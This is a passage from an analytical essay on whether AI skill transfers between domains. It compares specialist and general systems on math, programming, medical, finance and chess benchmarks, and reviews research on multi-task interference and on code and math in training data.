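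The researchers tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, each with one to four variations, and every kind scored substantially lower on the altered games. They also had 128 people practice an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, tested them on it and then on a variation, and concluded that people adapted far better. One agent, IMPALA, lost points but stayed above the expert human level on average. It used a more complex network than most of the others, which suggests that a network's design affects how brittle its skill is. All the agents had trained on unaltered games, where relying on the opponent's paddle had never lowered their scores.

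### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero's knowledge was limited to chess, but humans could learn some of it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for searching the network for chess concepts that go beyond what human players know. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using positions that illustrated each one, and all four got better at solving such positions. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice with unusual positions.

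The task was chess throughout and only the learner changed, so this is not transfer in the sense of the formula. It does show that humans could use some of what AlphaZero learned through self-play. A grandmaster might apply such an idea outside chess, but AlphaZero had no opportunity to do so. Researchers also had to find the concepts and choose the examples.

### How much this narrowness proves

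This record is weak evidence that superhuman skill tends to stay narrow, because most of these systems had no way to display skill in another domain. AlphaZero's chess network takes in a board and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the result, so its games would not reveal whether chess training had also made it better at negotiation. Researchers could check for a hidden benefit by attaching new inputs and outputs and measuring whether the network learned a second task faster than one with random weights.

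Training also did not reward these systems for acquiring a second skill. AlphaFold's score, for example, did not depend on whether it could write software. Baxter's warning about learners with a single task implies that we should expect these systems to be narrow whether or not networks are capable of more. Using separate networks for separate games was also a design choice, and DeepMind's Gato later played many games with a single set of weights.

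The Go and Atari failures are better evidence, because missing inputs and outputs cannot explain them. KataGo's input showed the ring-shaped group, and KataGo could play the moves that would save it. Lack of practice explains its original weakness, but does not fully explain why the repairs failed. In the nine-round experiment, the defender played 18% of its training games against an adversary that used rings, but still did not learn a rule that covered the next variation. If training on some rings does not reliably transfer to others, it would be surprising for it to transfer to hacking.

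That argument applies to networks that get nearly all their data from one activity. A language model trains on text from nearly every domain and can show skill in any of them through the same interface. Its training text may include an explanation of how to defend a ring of stones, something KataGo had to learn from wins and losses. The narrow systems are therefore weak evidence about whether skill spreads in a network trained on broad data. They do show that an AI can surpass every human at a demanding task without general intelligence, so a superhuman hacking system would not necessarily be good at persuasion.

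## Contests between general and specialist systems

AlphaZero and AlphaFold competed only with other specialists, because no general system of their time could do the same work. Developers have since given general and specialist systems the same tests in mathematics, programming, medicine and finance. The results help test Hanson's view that competence consists of many separate pieces.

### Olympiad mathematics

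The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six hard problems for school-age mathematicians, worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialist systems that attempted the 2024 problems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. To train it, DeepMind fine-tuned its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of these statements, and AlphaZero's training algorithm reinforced the steps that led to verified ones. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model trained on artificial geometry problems with a program that derives consequences by fixed rules.

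At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved neither of the combinatorics problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the contest problems.

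A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several solutions at once, scored 35 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problems, wrote proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. But DeepMind had prepared this version with extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a collection of good solutions, and general hints about IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart give no score for the model without this help, so it is unclear how much of the result came from general reasoning.

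AlphaProof had also depended on Gemini, so the two olympiads were a comparison between two ways of adapting general models to mathematics. The approach that stayed closer to the general model scored higher.

### FrontierMath

The silver medal prompted Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, to build a harder test called FrontierMath. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for the test, reports that models solved 2% of the problems at its launch in December 2024 and that the organisers expected them to stay below 5% for years. Within months, models scored between 10% and 25%. In May 2025, Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write a fourth tier of problems that could occupy a professional or an exceptionally gifted graduate student.

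When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it, according to the technology news site QbitAI. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and its successor GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues) reported 48% for a Google system in which a coordinating agent assigns literature searches, programming and proofs to other agents. All the agents run on standard commercial models with no extra training. The underlying model scored 19% by itself, so organising the work this way accounted for more than half of the result.

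Less than four months later, general models had passed that score. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of this rise may come from changes to the test. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and in June 2026 Epoch revised 135 of the 350 and removed 12. The 48% comes from the old set, while the September scores come from the corrected one. Before June, a model could have solved a faulty problem correctly and been marked wrong.

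OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If its models had learned those answers, they should do better on these 28 than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the reverse for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. OpenAI's announcement gives no such breakdown for Astra.

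Astra is a general product by any ordinary standard. The same model scores 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws and leads OpenAI's comparisons in computer use and health advice. OpenAI does not disclose in the announcement how much of Astra's training was mathematics. Astra's Tier 4 result does not show that it is superhuman, since no group of leading mathematicians has set a score for comparison. Original results are better evidence of superhuman ability. For instance, OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240.

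### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares hand-built contest strategies with further general training. It starts from o1, a general model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI adapted o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO, and called the result o1-ioi. The adaptation had two parts. OpenAI first continued the reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

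1. Split each contest problem into its separately scored parts, and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has written, and group together those with identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups by a learned estimate of quality and by the errors they make on tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest parts.

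The later model, o3, received more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. The researchers generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing.

At the IOI itself, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the original limit of 50.

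On the contest website CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it further to 2214. But o3 reached 2724 without that procedure. In training, o3 had also learned to check its work by a method that resembles part of the engineers' design. It often writes a slow, simple program and compares the outputs with those of its fast one.

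The experiment doesn't isolate the value of generality, because o3 had more training than o1-ioi as well as less engineering. OpenAI would have had to run o3 with the hand-built procedure to separate the two, and the paper reports no such run. Later work suggests that the procedure would have helped. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems using gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs.

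Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that their general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, earned about 273 of the 600 points on the 2025 problems with single attempts. Fine-tuning it on 477,642 worked solutions, all written by another general model, raised the score to 304. The score rose to 502 with a contest strategy that submits ten varied programs in each of five rounds and uses their scores to guide the next round.

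Ficek and colleagues built a version of their system for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and ran it under the contestants' limits before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, and the top contestant scored 498.27. The result is unofficial because the organisers did not supervise the run. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

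A specialised system holds this record, but little of its lead comes from specialised knowledge. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the general model GLM 5.2 earned 66.0% of the points, while the fine-tuned Nemotron earned 50.7%. The comparison included only models with downloadable weights, which leaves out Astra. A stronger general model using the same strategy might well beat the record.

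### Medicine and finance

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. In May 2023, Singhal, Tu and colleagues reported that it scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. By November, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft had got 90.2% from GPT-4 without further medical training (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023). For each question, they showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked reasoning it had written itself, asked the new question five times with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.

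The gap was wider in finance. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on roughly half financial documents and half general text. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues found that it scored about 43% on a test of multi-step questions about company reports, while GPT-4 scored about 76%. Human experts score about 89%.

These results are old, and newer comparisons often leave out specialist systems. OpenAI's 2026 comparison on HealthBench Professional, a test of advice to clinicians, lists Astra at 63.4% alongside five other models, all general, so it cannot show whether a medical specialist built with today's methods would do better.

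In *Specialist or Generalist?*, Shi, Su and colleagues (2023) trained copies of one small model, LLaMA-7B, either on 10,000 examples of a target task or on a broad set of instructions and answers. The specialist copies scored higher on every task, with 98% against 92% at judging whether customer reviews were favourable and 80% against 53% across a wide range of classification problems. Specialised training therefore helps a great deal when both kinds of system start from the same network, so GPT-4 probably beat the medical and financial specialists because it started from a much stronger one.

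Shi and colleagues also gave some copies the general training before the specialised training. The general stage raised accuracy from 65.4% to 71.3% when the specialised stage used 2,000 classification examples, but only from 80.0% to 80.2% when it used 10,000. This fits Ben-David and colleagues' theory, in which skill learned elsewhere matters most when data for the target task are scarce.

### Chess

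Chess is the clearest case in which specialists have kept their lead. As recently as December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) found only one general model, OpenAI's o3, that could beat the average user of the website chess.com. General models have improved quickly since then. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several play 32 games each against chess programs of known strength, and estimated their ratings on the scale of the website Lichess:

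- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 2071
- median holder of the FIDE Master title, two ranks below grandmaster: 2470
- median grandmaster: 2730

Both models would beat most casual players and lose to most masters. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test Astra. The best specialists are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. Those ratings come from a list for chess programs that uses its own scale, so subtracting 2201 from them does not measure the gap exactly.

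The type of network used in general language models can play chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language model of the Llama family that reached grandmaster level, with an estimated rating of 2630, after training on chess data. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN by connecting a small general language model to one of Leela's networks and training the pair on chess questions and explanations. QUEEN reached 2697 with roughly a thousandth of the parameters of the largest general models. A version without Leela's network, tested early in training, did no better than a model that lost all its games. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, used as the judge, rated GPT-5.6 Sol's descriptions of chess ideas as more accurate than QUEEN's.

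General models also vary in strength from game to game. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments among the leading models of February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and at Werewolf, a party game of deception, but lost money at two-player poker because it folded too often. GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament and came fourth at chess.

### Where the contests stand

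General systems have hardly been tested against specialist ones at predicting protein structure or forecasting the weather. Astra's announcement includes several biology and chemistry tests, but none covers either task.

| Domain | Specialist | Generalist | First to reach expert level | Ahead in the latest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 of 42 (July 2024) | Gemini Deep Think, 35 of 42 (July 2025) | Specialist | Generalist |
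| FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI co-mathematician, 48% (May 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% (September 2026, corrected problems) | Generalist | Generalist |
| Programming olympiad | NVIDIA's contest system, 535.4 of 600 (2026 problems) | o3, 395.64 of 600 (2024 problems) | Generalist for a gold-medal score; specialist for beating the top human | Specialist overall; generalist on single attempts |
| Medical exam questions | Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% (May 2023) | GPT-4, 90.2% (November 2023) | Specialist | Generalist |
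| Questions on company reports | BloombergGPT, about 43% (2023) | GPT-4, about 76% (2023) | Neither | Generalist |
| Chess | Stockfish, 3652 on the chess programs' scale (April 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201 on the Lichess scale (October 2026) | Specialist | Specialist |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2, median error of 0.96 ångströms (2020) | No comparable score | Specialist | Specialist |
| Weather | GraphCast, better than the leading physics-based system on 90% of measures (2023) | No comparable score | Specialist | Specialist |

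The AI co-mathematician and NVIDIA's system count as specialists here because their developers built them for one domain, although both run on general models.

### Why generalists win some contests and lose others

One possible explanation is that generalists win where people have written down the domain's knowledge. Mathematics, programming, medicine and finance all have large literatures. Protein coordinates and atmospheric measurements are mostly numbers, which a model trained mainly on text gets little practice predicting.

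Chess fits this explanation less well, since people have published a great many games and books about it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues analysed tournament games that suggest why this literature has not been enough. Strong and weak models were about equal in the opening, which players learn largely from published theory, but the weaker models fell behind in the middle of the game and tried more illegal moves as it went on. Text can supply opening moves and general principles, but a player also has to calculate in positions that nobody has written about.

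In the table, specialists lead in some domains where results can be checked automatically, and generalists lead in others. Computers can check Lean proofs, contest programs and chess results, and they can compare a predicted protein shape or forecast with measurements. Automatic checking helps both kinds of system, and AlphaProof, a specialist, and o3, a generalist, both learned from attempts that a machine could grade. It may explain how far a system surpasses human level, but it doesn't explain which kind of system does so.

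Spending is a better explanation if it means the effort put into a particular domain. Total budgets would predict the wrong winner in chess, where a small model like QUEEN easily beats systems that cost far more. Companies that sell general models have strong reasons to make them good at code and mathematics and little reason to make them good at chess. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. The explanation is hard to test because developers rarely publish what they spend on each skill. If it is right, a leading general model given serious chess training should reach grandmaster strength, as the much smaller Llama model did.

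On this reading, the general winners are weaker evidence for a compact core of intelligence than the table suggests. Hanson's critics could point out that many purpose-built systems lost within a few years. They could add that, according to Epoch AI, earlier language models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks after training on largely unsorted web text. Hanson could reply that Deep Think had extra theorem-proving data and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning, so developers may still be training each skill separately within one network.

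### Which kind arrives first

Specialist systems have usually been the first to reach clearly superhuman skill, as they were in chess, Go, poker, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, where no general model has yet matched them. The system that outscored every human contestant on the 2026 programming problems was a specialised version of a general model. Research mathematics may be an exception, because general models produced the strongest results on FrontierMath and no specialist reached that level before them.

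In domains that depend heavily on text, the specialists' lead has been short. Gemini passed AlphaProof's olympiad score after twelve months. GPT-4 overtook Med-PaLM 2 in about six months, and o3 overtook o1-ioi in less than that. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, a specialist that excels at one would give people perhaps a year's warning before general models could match it. Those models would have the new skill along with all their others, whereas Drexler expected the skills to be in separate services.

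A general model that never matches a specialist system can still use it. The chess engine Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a model that can operate a computer could install it and play its moves. Where such a tool exists, the model's unaided rating understates what it can do.

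## Training one network on many tasks

Researchers can test whether one skill produces another by training a small network on several tasks together, training others on each task alone, and comparing the scores. They cannot tell this from a general model's contests against specialists, because its developers may have trained it for both skills.

### How tasks conflict

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. A task's loss measures the network's error on that task, and its gradient is the direction of weight change that lowers the loss fastest. (Textbooks usually define the gradient as the opposite, uphill direction, but the test for conflict gives the same answer either way.)

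Imagine a network with only two weights. Task 1 has the gradient g1 = (1, 0), so it improves when the first weight rises. Task 2 has the gradient g2 = (−0.5, 1), so it improves when the second weight rises and the first falls. To check for conflict, multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives the dot product:

g1 · g2 = (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 1) = −0.5

Because the dot product is negative, a small step along g1 helps task 1 and hurts task 2. If it were positive, a small training step on one task would also help the other, which is positive transfer over a single step. Dividing the dot product by the product of the two gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, here about −0.45. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

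Conflict between gradients does not always make a task worse. A network training on both tasks follows the sum of their gradients, (0.5, 1), which has a positive dot product with each of them, so both tasks improve. Task 1 improves half as fast as it would from a step along g1 alone. If task 1 has a much larger gradient, such as (10, 0), the sum is (9.5, 1). Its dot product with g2 is −3.75, so task 2 gets worse.

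Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between tasks' gradients seriously harms training when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A gradient gives the slope only at the network's current weights. Where the loss curves steeply upwards, a step helps the task with the larger gradient less than the slope predicts, and hurts the other task more.

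Their repair, called PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

new g1 = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) × g2

Here |g2|², the squared length of g2, is 1.25, so the new g1 is (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). It is at a right angle to g2, so a small step along it still helps task 1 and no longer hurts task 2. The same operation turns g2 into (0, 1). In the lopsided case, the new gradients add up to (8, 5), and both tasks improve.

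Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, such as reaching for a point or pressing a button. An ordinary shared network learned fewer than half the tasks in each set. With PCGrad, it learned all 10 in the smaller set and about 70% of the larger one. Separate networks eventually did equally well, but needed about 2 million more practice steps for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger. On 20 image-classification tasks, the shared network with PCGrad was more accurate than separate networks, at 71% against 67.7%.

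*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step and a convergence proof that covers only two tasks. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad's projection reduces both to zero and neither task improves. Projection can stop one task from hurting another, but it cannot create anything useful for them to share.

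### Which vision tasks help each other

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues measured these effects on five image-analysis tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating which way each surface faces, finding distinctive points and finding edges. Their images came from scans of about 600 buildings. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of tasks, and compared each two-task network with two half-size networks trained separately, which together took about as much computing to run.

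With five tasks, there are 20 results for performance on one task when the network is also trained on another. The table summarises them with medians and counts calculated from the published results.

| Network and training data | Average change | Median change | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters, 3.9 million images | −1.2% | +1.4% | 11 of 20 |
| 16.5 million parameters, 3.9 million images | +13.5% | +1.5% | 12 of 20 |
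| 16.5 million parameters, 200,000 images | +2.6% | −3.2% | 8 of 20 |

Standley and colleagues conclude that tasks are much more likely to benefit from joint training in the larger network. The averages support this, but the medians and counts hardly change. Most of the improvement in the average comes from four large gains in finding edges and one in finding distinctive points.

The last row counts against the theory that sharing helps most when data are scarce, because most results got worse with about 5% of the images. Baxter's theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find features that suit all the tasks.

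Training a network on two tasks together often helped only one of them. Adding the surface-direction task improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks, including those in a further experiment with different tasks, while performance on surface direction tended to fall. So even if training on mathematics improved hacking, training on hacking might not improve mathematics.

Similarity between tasks was also a poor predictor of whether training them together would help. Depth and surface direction both concern three-dimensional shape, and earlier research on the same images had found them to be the best pair when a network learned one task and then adapted to the other. But in the smaller network, training on both together slightly lowered average performance. Standley and colleagues found no correlation in any of their experiments between how well two tasks worked in sequence and how well they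 worked together. Results from the smaller network also did not predict those from the larger one, so these results may not apply to networks thousands of times larger.

### Languages that compete for space

Translation systems can combine many more tasks, because each pair of languages counts as one. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan et al., 2019) studied a single network that translated between many languages. According to *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020), the network had 25 billion pairs of matching sentences to learn from, with around 2 billion for the largest language pairs and 35,000 for the smallest.

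Sharing a network improved translation for languages with little training data but worsened it for languages with a lot. Training more often on the languages with little data improved their translations further, but made translations for the others significantly worse. *GShard* (2020) attributes the loss to limited capacity. Each added language leaves less of the network for the others, and a language with plenty of its own examples gains little from sharing. A larger network reduces this problem.

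*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that multilingual networks recognised Kyrgyz, Swedish and Turkish better than single-language networks did, but Spanish, French and Italian worse. Giving languages with less data a larger share of the training reduced the average error rate from 15.3% to 13.6%, and only French, which had the most data, did worse.

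Developers can also reduce interference by giving each language some weights of its own. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Hyper-Adapters* (2022) notes that weights reserved for Nepali cannot benefit from the more plentiful data in Hindi, a related language. Separating the languages completely would eliminate interference, but also any benefit from shared training. Enlarging the network requires more computing but lets the languages keep sharing weights. *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) cites evidence that capacity may be the most important factor, with larger models translating better across languages.

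These results suggest that joint training can narrow the gap between skills, because it helps those with little data and holds back those with a lot. If political strategy shared something important with mathematics or programming, it might gain from them as Nepali gains from Hindi. But languages share grammar and meaning, and nobody has measured how much political strategy shares with either field.

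### When competition turns into benefit

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, separate the help from the interference in one equation. They ran more than 250 experiments on text, code, images, speech, molecules written as strings of symbols, and combinations of text with images or speech. They converted everything into tokens, the small units that language models predict. For two kinds of data in equal amounts, their equation is:

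joint loss = average separate loss − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

- The average separate loss comes from two networks, each as large as the joint one and trained on one kind of data.
- C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other.
- A / N^α is interference that shrinks as N, the number of parameters, grows.
- B / D^β is interference that shrinks as D, the total number of tokens, grows.

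The joint network does better than separate networks when C is larger than the sum of the two interference terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 0.10. If the interference terms add up to 0.30 in a small network, joint training raises the loss by 0.20. If they add up to 0.04 in a large network, it lowers the loss by 0.06. If C is instead zero because the two kinds of data have nothing useful in common, the large network's loss is 0.04 higher than that of the separate networks, and making the network even larger can at best close that gap.

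For speech and text, the fitted equation predicted that benefit would overtake interference at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter network on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate networks. This network was far larger than the 6.7-billion-parameter models used to fit the equation. But they tested only this pair at that size, and the score averages speech and text, so a large gain in one could hide a small loss in the other.

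Part of the conclusion is also built into the equation, which assumes that both interference terms shrink toward zero with scale while C stays fixed. The successful prediction supports that assumption for speech and text, but C could be too small to notice for other pairs.

Skills within one network did not always improve together. A network with 2.7 billion parameters made no progress on speech for roughly 15,000 steps while its average performance kept improving. Such pauses were rarer in larger networks, so scale may also make skills improve more evenly during training.

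Training on two sources separately may never be enough for a task that requires information from both at once. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, built an example from pictures and recordings of digits. For one of its answers, the network had to add a digit it saw to a digit it heard and give the last digit of the total, so neither digit alone was any help. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings did not improve this answer. Matched pairs improved it only after the network had about 2,900 different pairs and had trained on pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats.

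Their network had only 476,000 parameters, and a language model that can reason in steps has other ways to combine what it knows. Still, the experiment shows how a network could have two skills without being able to use them together. This could limit it on tasks that need both, such as hacking into a system by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Different kinds of text can compete as well. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open language models whose training mixtures are known. Models trained on more books and encyclopaedias improved more slowly at programming than expected from their total amount of data. This is a correlation, and the models also differ in other ways. Encyclopaedias may not themselves damage programming skill, since in a training run of fixed length they take the place of other text.

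### One network for many games

DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold conversations and control a robot arm. Multi-Game Decision Transformers (2022) trained one network of up to 200 million parameters to play many Atari games. Neither network became superhuman across its tasks, and learning many tasks does not show that any of them improved the others.

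*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) compares shared and separate networks on 26 Atari games. The networks are world models, which predict what happens next from the recent frames and the player's action. Kim recorded 100,000 steps of each game, equivalent to about two hours of human play. A trained program chose the moves, with many random actions at first and fewer later, so that the recordings covered both mistakes and skilled play.

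Kim first trained a separate world model for each game, at sizes from about 6 million to 300 million parameters, and tested its predictions on recordings kept out of training:

- In 12 games, larger networks predicted better.
- In 6, even small networks did about as well as large ones.
- In 6, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, the largest networks did worse than medium-sized ones.
- In Pong and Q*bert, growth hurt at first and then helped.

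The large networks that did worse had overfitted, matching their training recordings almost perfectly but predicting new ones less well.

Kim then trained one network on all 26 games. In each of the four games Kim shows as examples, it predicted worse than a separate network of the same size. Kim attributes the gap to the shared network dividing its capacity among the games. But once the shared network was large enough to fit its training recordings almost perfectly, further growth, up to about 1.2 billion parameters, improved its predictions or left them unchanged in every game. Growth did not cause overfitting, even in games where it had done so for the separate networks.

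Kim reports that the specialists still had the lowest error. Larger shared networks never did worse than smaller shared networks, but positive transfer would require a shared network to beat a specialist at some game.

The shared network also had 26 times as much data in total, which might explain its stability. Kim tested this by keeping the total at 100,000 frames. A network trained only on the game Amidar began to overfit between 12 and 24 layers. When recordings of another game, Assault, replaced half of the Amidar frames, the network's predictions for Amidar kept improving up to 48 layers. Replacing half with a different game, Gopher, had a much weaker effect. Variety can therefore reduce overfitting without extra data, but the benefit depends on the second game. Kim calls these results preliminary.

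World models are useful because other programs can practise inside them. Programs that practised in Kim's separate world models closed a median of 77% of the gap between random play and the score of the program that made the recordings. Kim did not run this test with the shared network, so the study does not show how well a program would learn by practising in it.

### What extra capacity buys

In translation, mixed-modal training and Kim's Atari experiments, sharing a network between tasks hurt performance less when the network was larger, as we would expect if interference is partly a capacity problem. A network with more weights can change in more directions, so training can more easily improve one task without affecting the others. The dot product of the tasks' gradients then moves from negative towards zero. Positive transfer requires a dot product above zero, which is possible only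 if the tasks have something in common.

In *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, Malashin and Ilyukhin (2025) trained a small network, with 2.5 million parameters, to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in images. They then continued training copies of it, each on a group of 200 kinds, using only images the original had already seen. When each network had to choose only among the kinds in a group, the specialist copies averaged 77.5% accuracy and the original 75.7%. Training on all 1,000 kinds had evidently left the original slightly less accurate within each group.

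But the original network's broad training had also taught it things that were useful for the specialists' tasks. For a group of 80 miscellaneous kinds, a specialist trained from scratch did 2.1 percentage points worse than the original network, while one that started as a copy of the original did 2.1 points better. (For these groups, a network got credit if either of its top two guesses was right.) The advantage of starting from a copy depended on how much data the specialist had. With 398 kinds of animal to learn from, the specialist trained from scratch did slightly better.

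Tasks interfere with each other less in a larger network, so a developer who trains one for hacking, persuasion and AI research can more easily get all three skills at once, even if none of them helps the others.

### Above human level

The networks in these experiments come close to superhuman performance on few of their tasks. Kim measures success against another program, and the vision and translation studies compare networks with each other. The experiments therefore give little direct evidence about what happens when a network is already better than every human at one of its tasks.

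The language results fit the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which a task with plenty of data gains little from other tasks. Chess, like French, has plenty of data, because self-play can generate an almost unlimited amount. Skill at chess might still help a related task that has less data, but the experiments with many tasks mostly combined closely related ones.

A direct test would use AlphaZero's method to train one network on chess, shogi and Go. Researchers would compare it with three separate networks of the same size, giving each game the same amount of self-play in both setups. A shared network that became stronger at chess than the chess specialist would demonstrate positive transfer at a superhuman level. If it only matched the specialist, the test would show that one network has enough capacity for all three games.

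## Training on code and mathematics

Developers have worked hard to make language models better at programming and mathematics, and researchers have studied whether training on either one improves other abilities. Most of their experiments add or remove one kind of training data and measure performance on other tasks.

### Code in pretraining

Many developers put code into pretraining data even for models not meant to write programs, because they believed it made models better in general. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *To Code, or Not to Code?* by pretraining 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In their simplest comparison, six of the smaller models each trained on 200 billion tokens and differed only in the share of code, with ordinary text making up the rest.

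Training on code gave a small advantage on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, which included answering questions and completing sentences. The model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher than the one trained only on text (a relative change, like a rise from 50 points to 51.7). Scores held up until code reached 75% of the data, but a model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the text-only model. Factual knowledge only got worse as the share of code rose, and was 3.4% lower at 25% code and 31% lower at 75%, as we would expect when code replaces text that contains the facts.

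The order of training mattered more than the mixture. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were mostly text scored 8.8% higher on the reasoning tests than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. This is modest positive transfer. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from existing models, estimates that the best share of code for this kind of reasoning is 15–25%.

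Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, found that training on code made a model worse at hard mathematics. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens of training data and separated two kinds that earlier studies had often combined: standalone programs with the comments removed, and documents that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They trained one model on everything and another without the standalone programs, which they replaced with more of all the other data. The model trained with the programs was better at programming, but its mathematics scores were 14% lower on average. The difference was negligible on GSM8K, a set of simple problems, but on the much harder OlympiadBench its score was 47% lower.

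Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw gains because their "code" included mixed documents and web-page markup, which contain a lot of ordinary knowledge and reasoning. That could be right, but both of Zhao and colleagues' models trained on the mixed documents, so the comparison does not measure what those documents contributed. The researchers also replaced the programs they removed with more of everything else, including mathematics, so the model trained without the programs may have done better at mathematics simply because it trained on more of it.

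The researchers also tested whether training on mathematics improves programming. Including mathematics data raised scores on two tests of contest programming by 37% and 11%, but lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code. In the earlier experiment, including programs did not help with hard mathematics.

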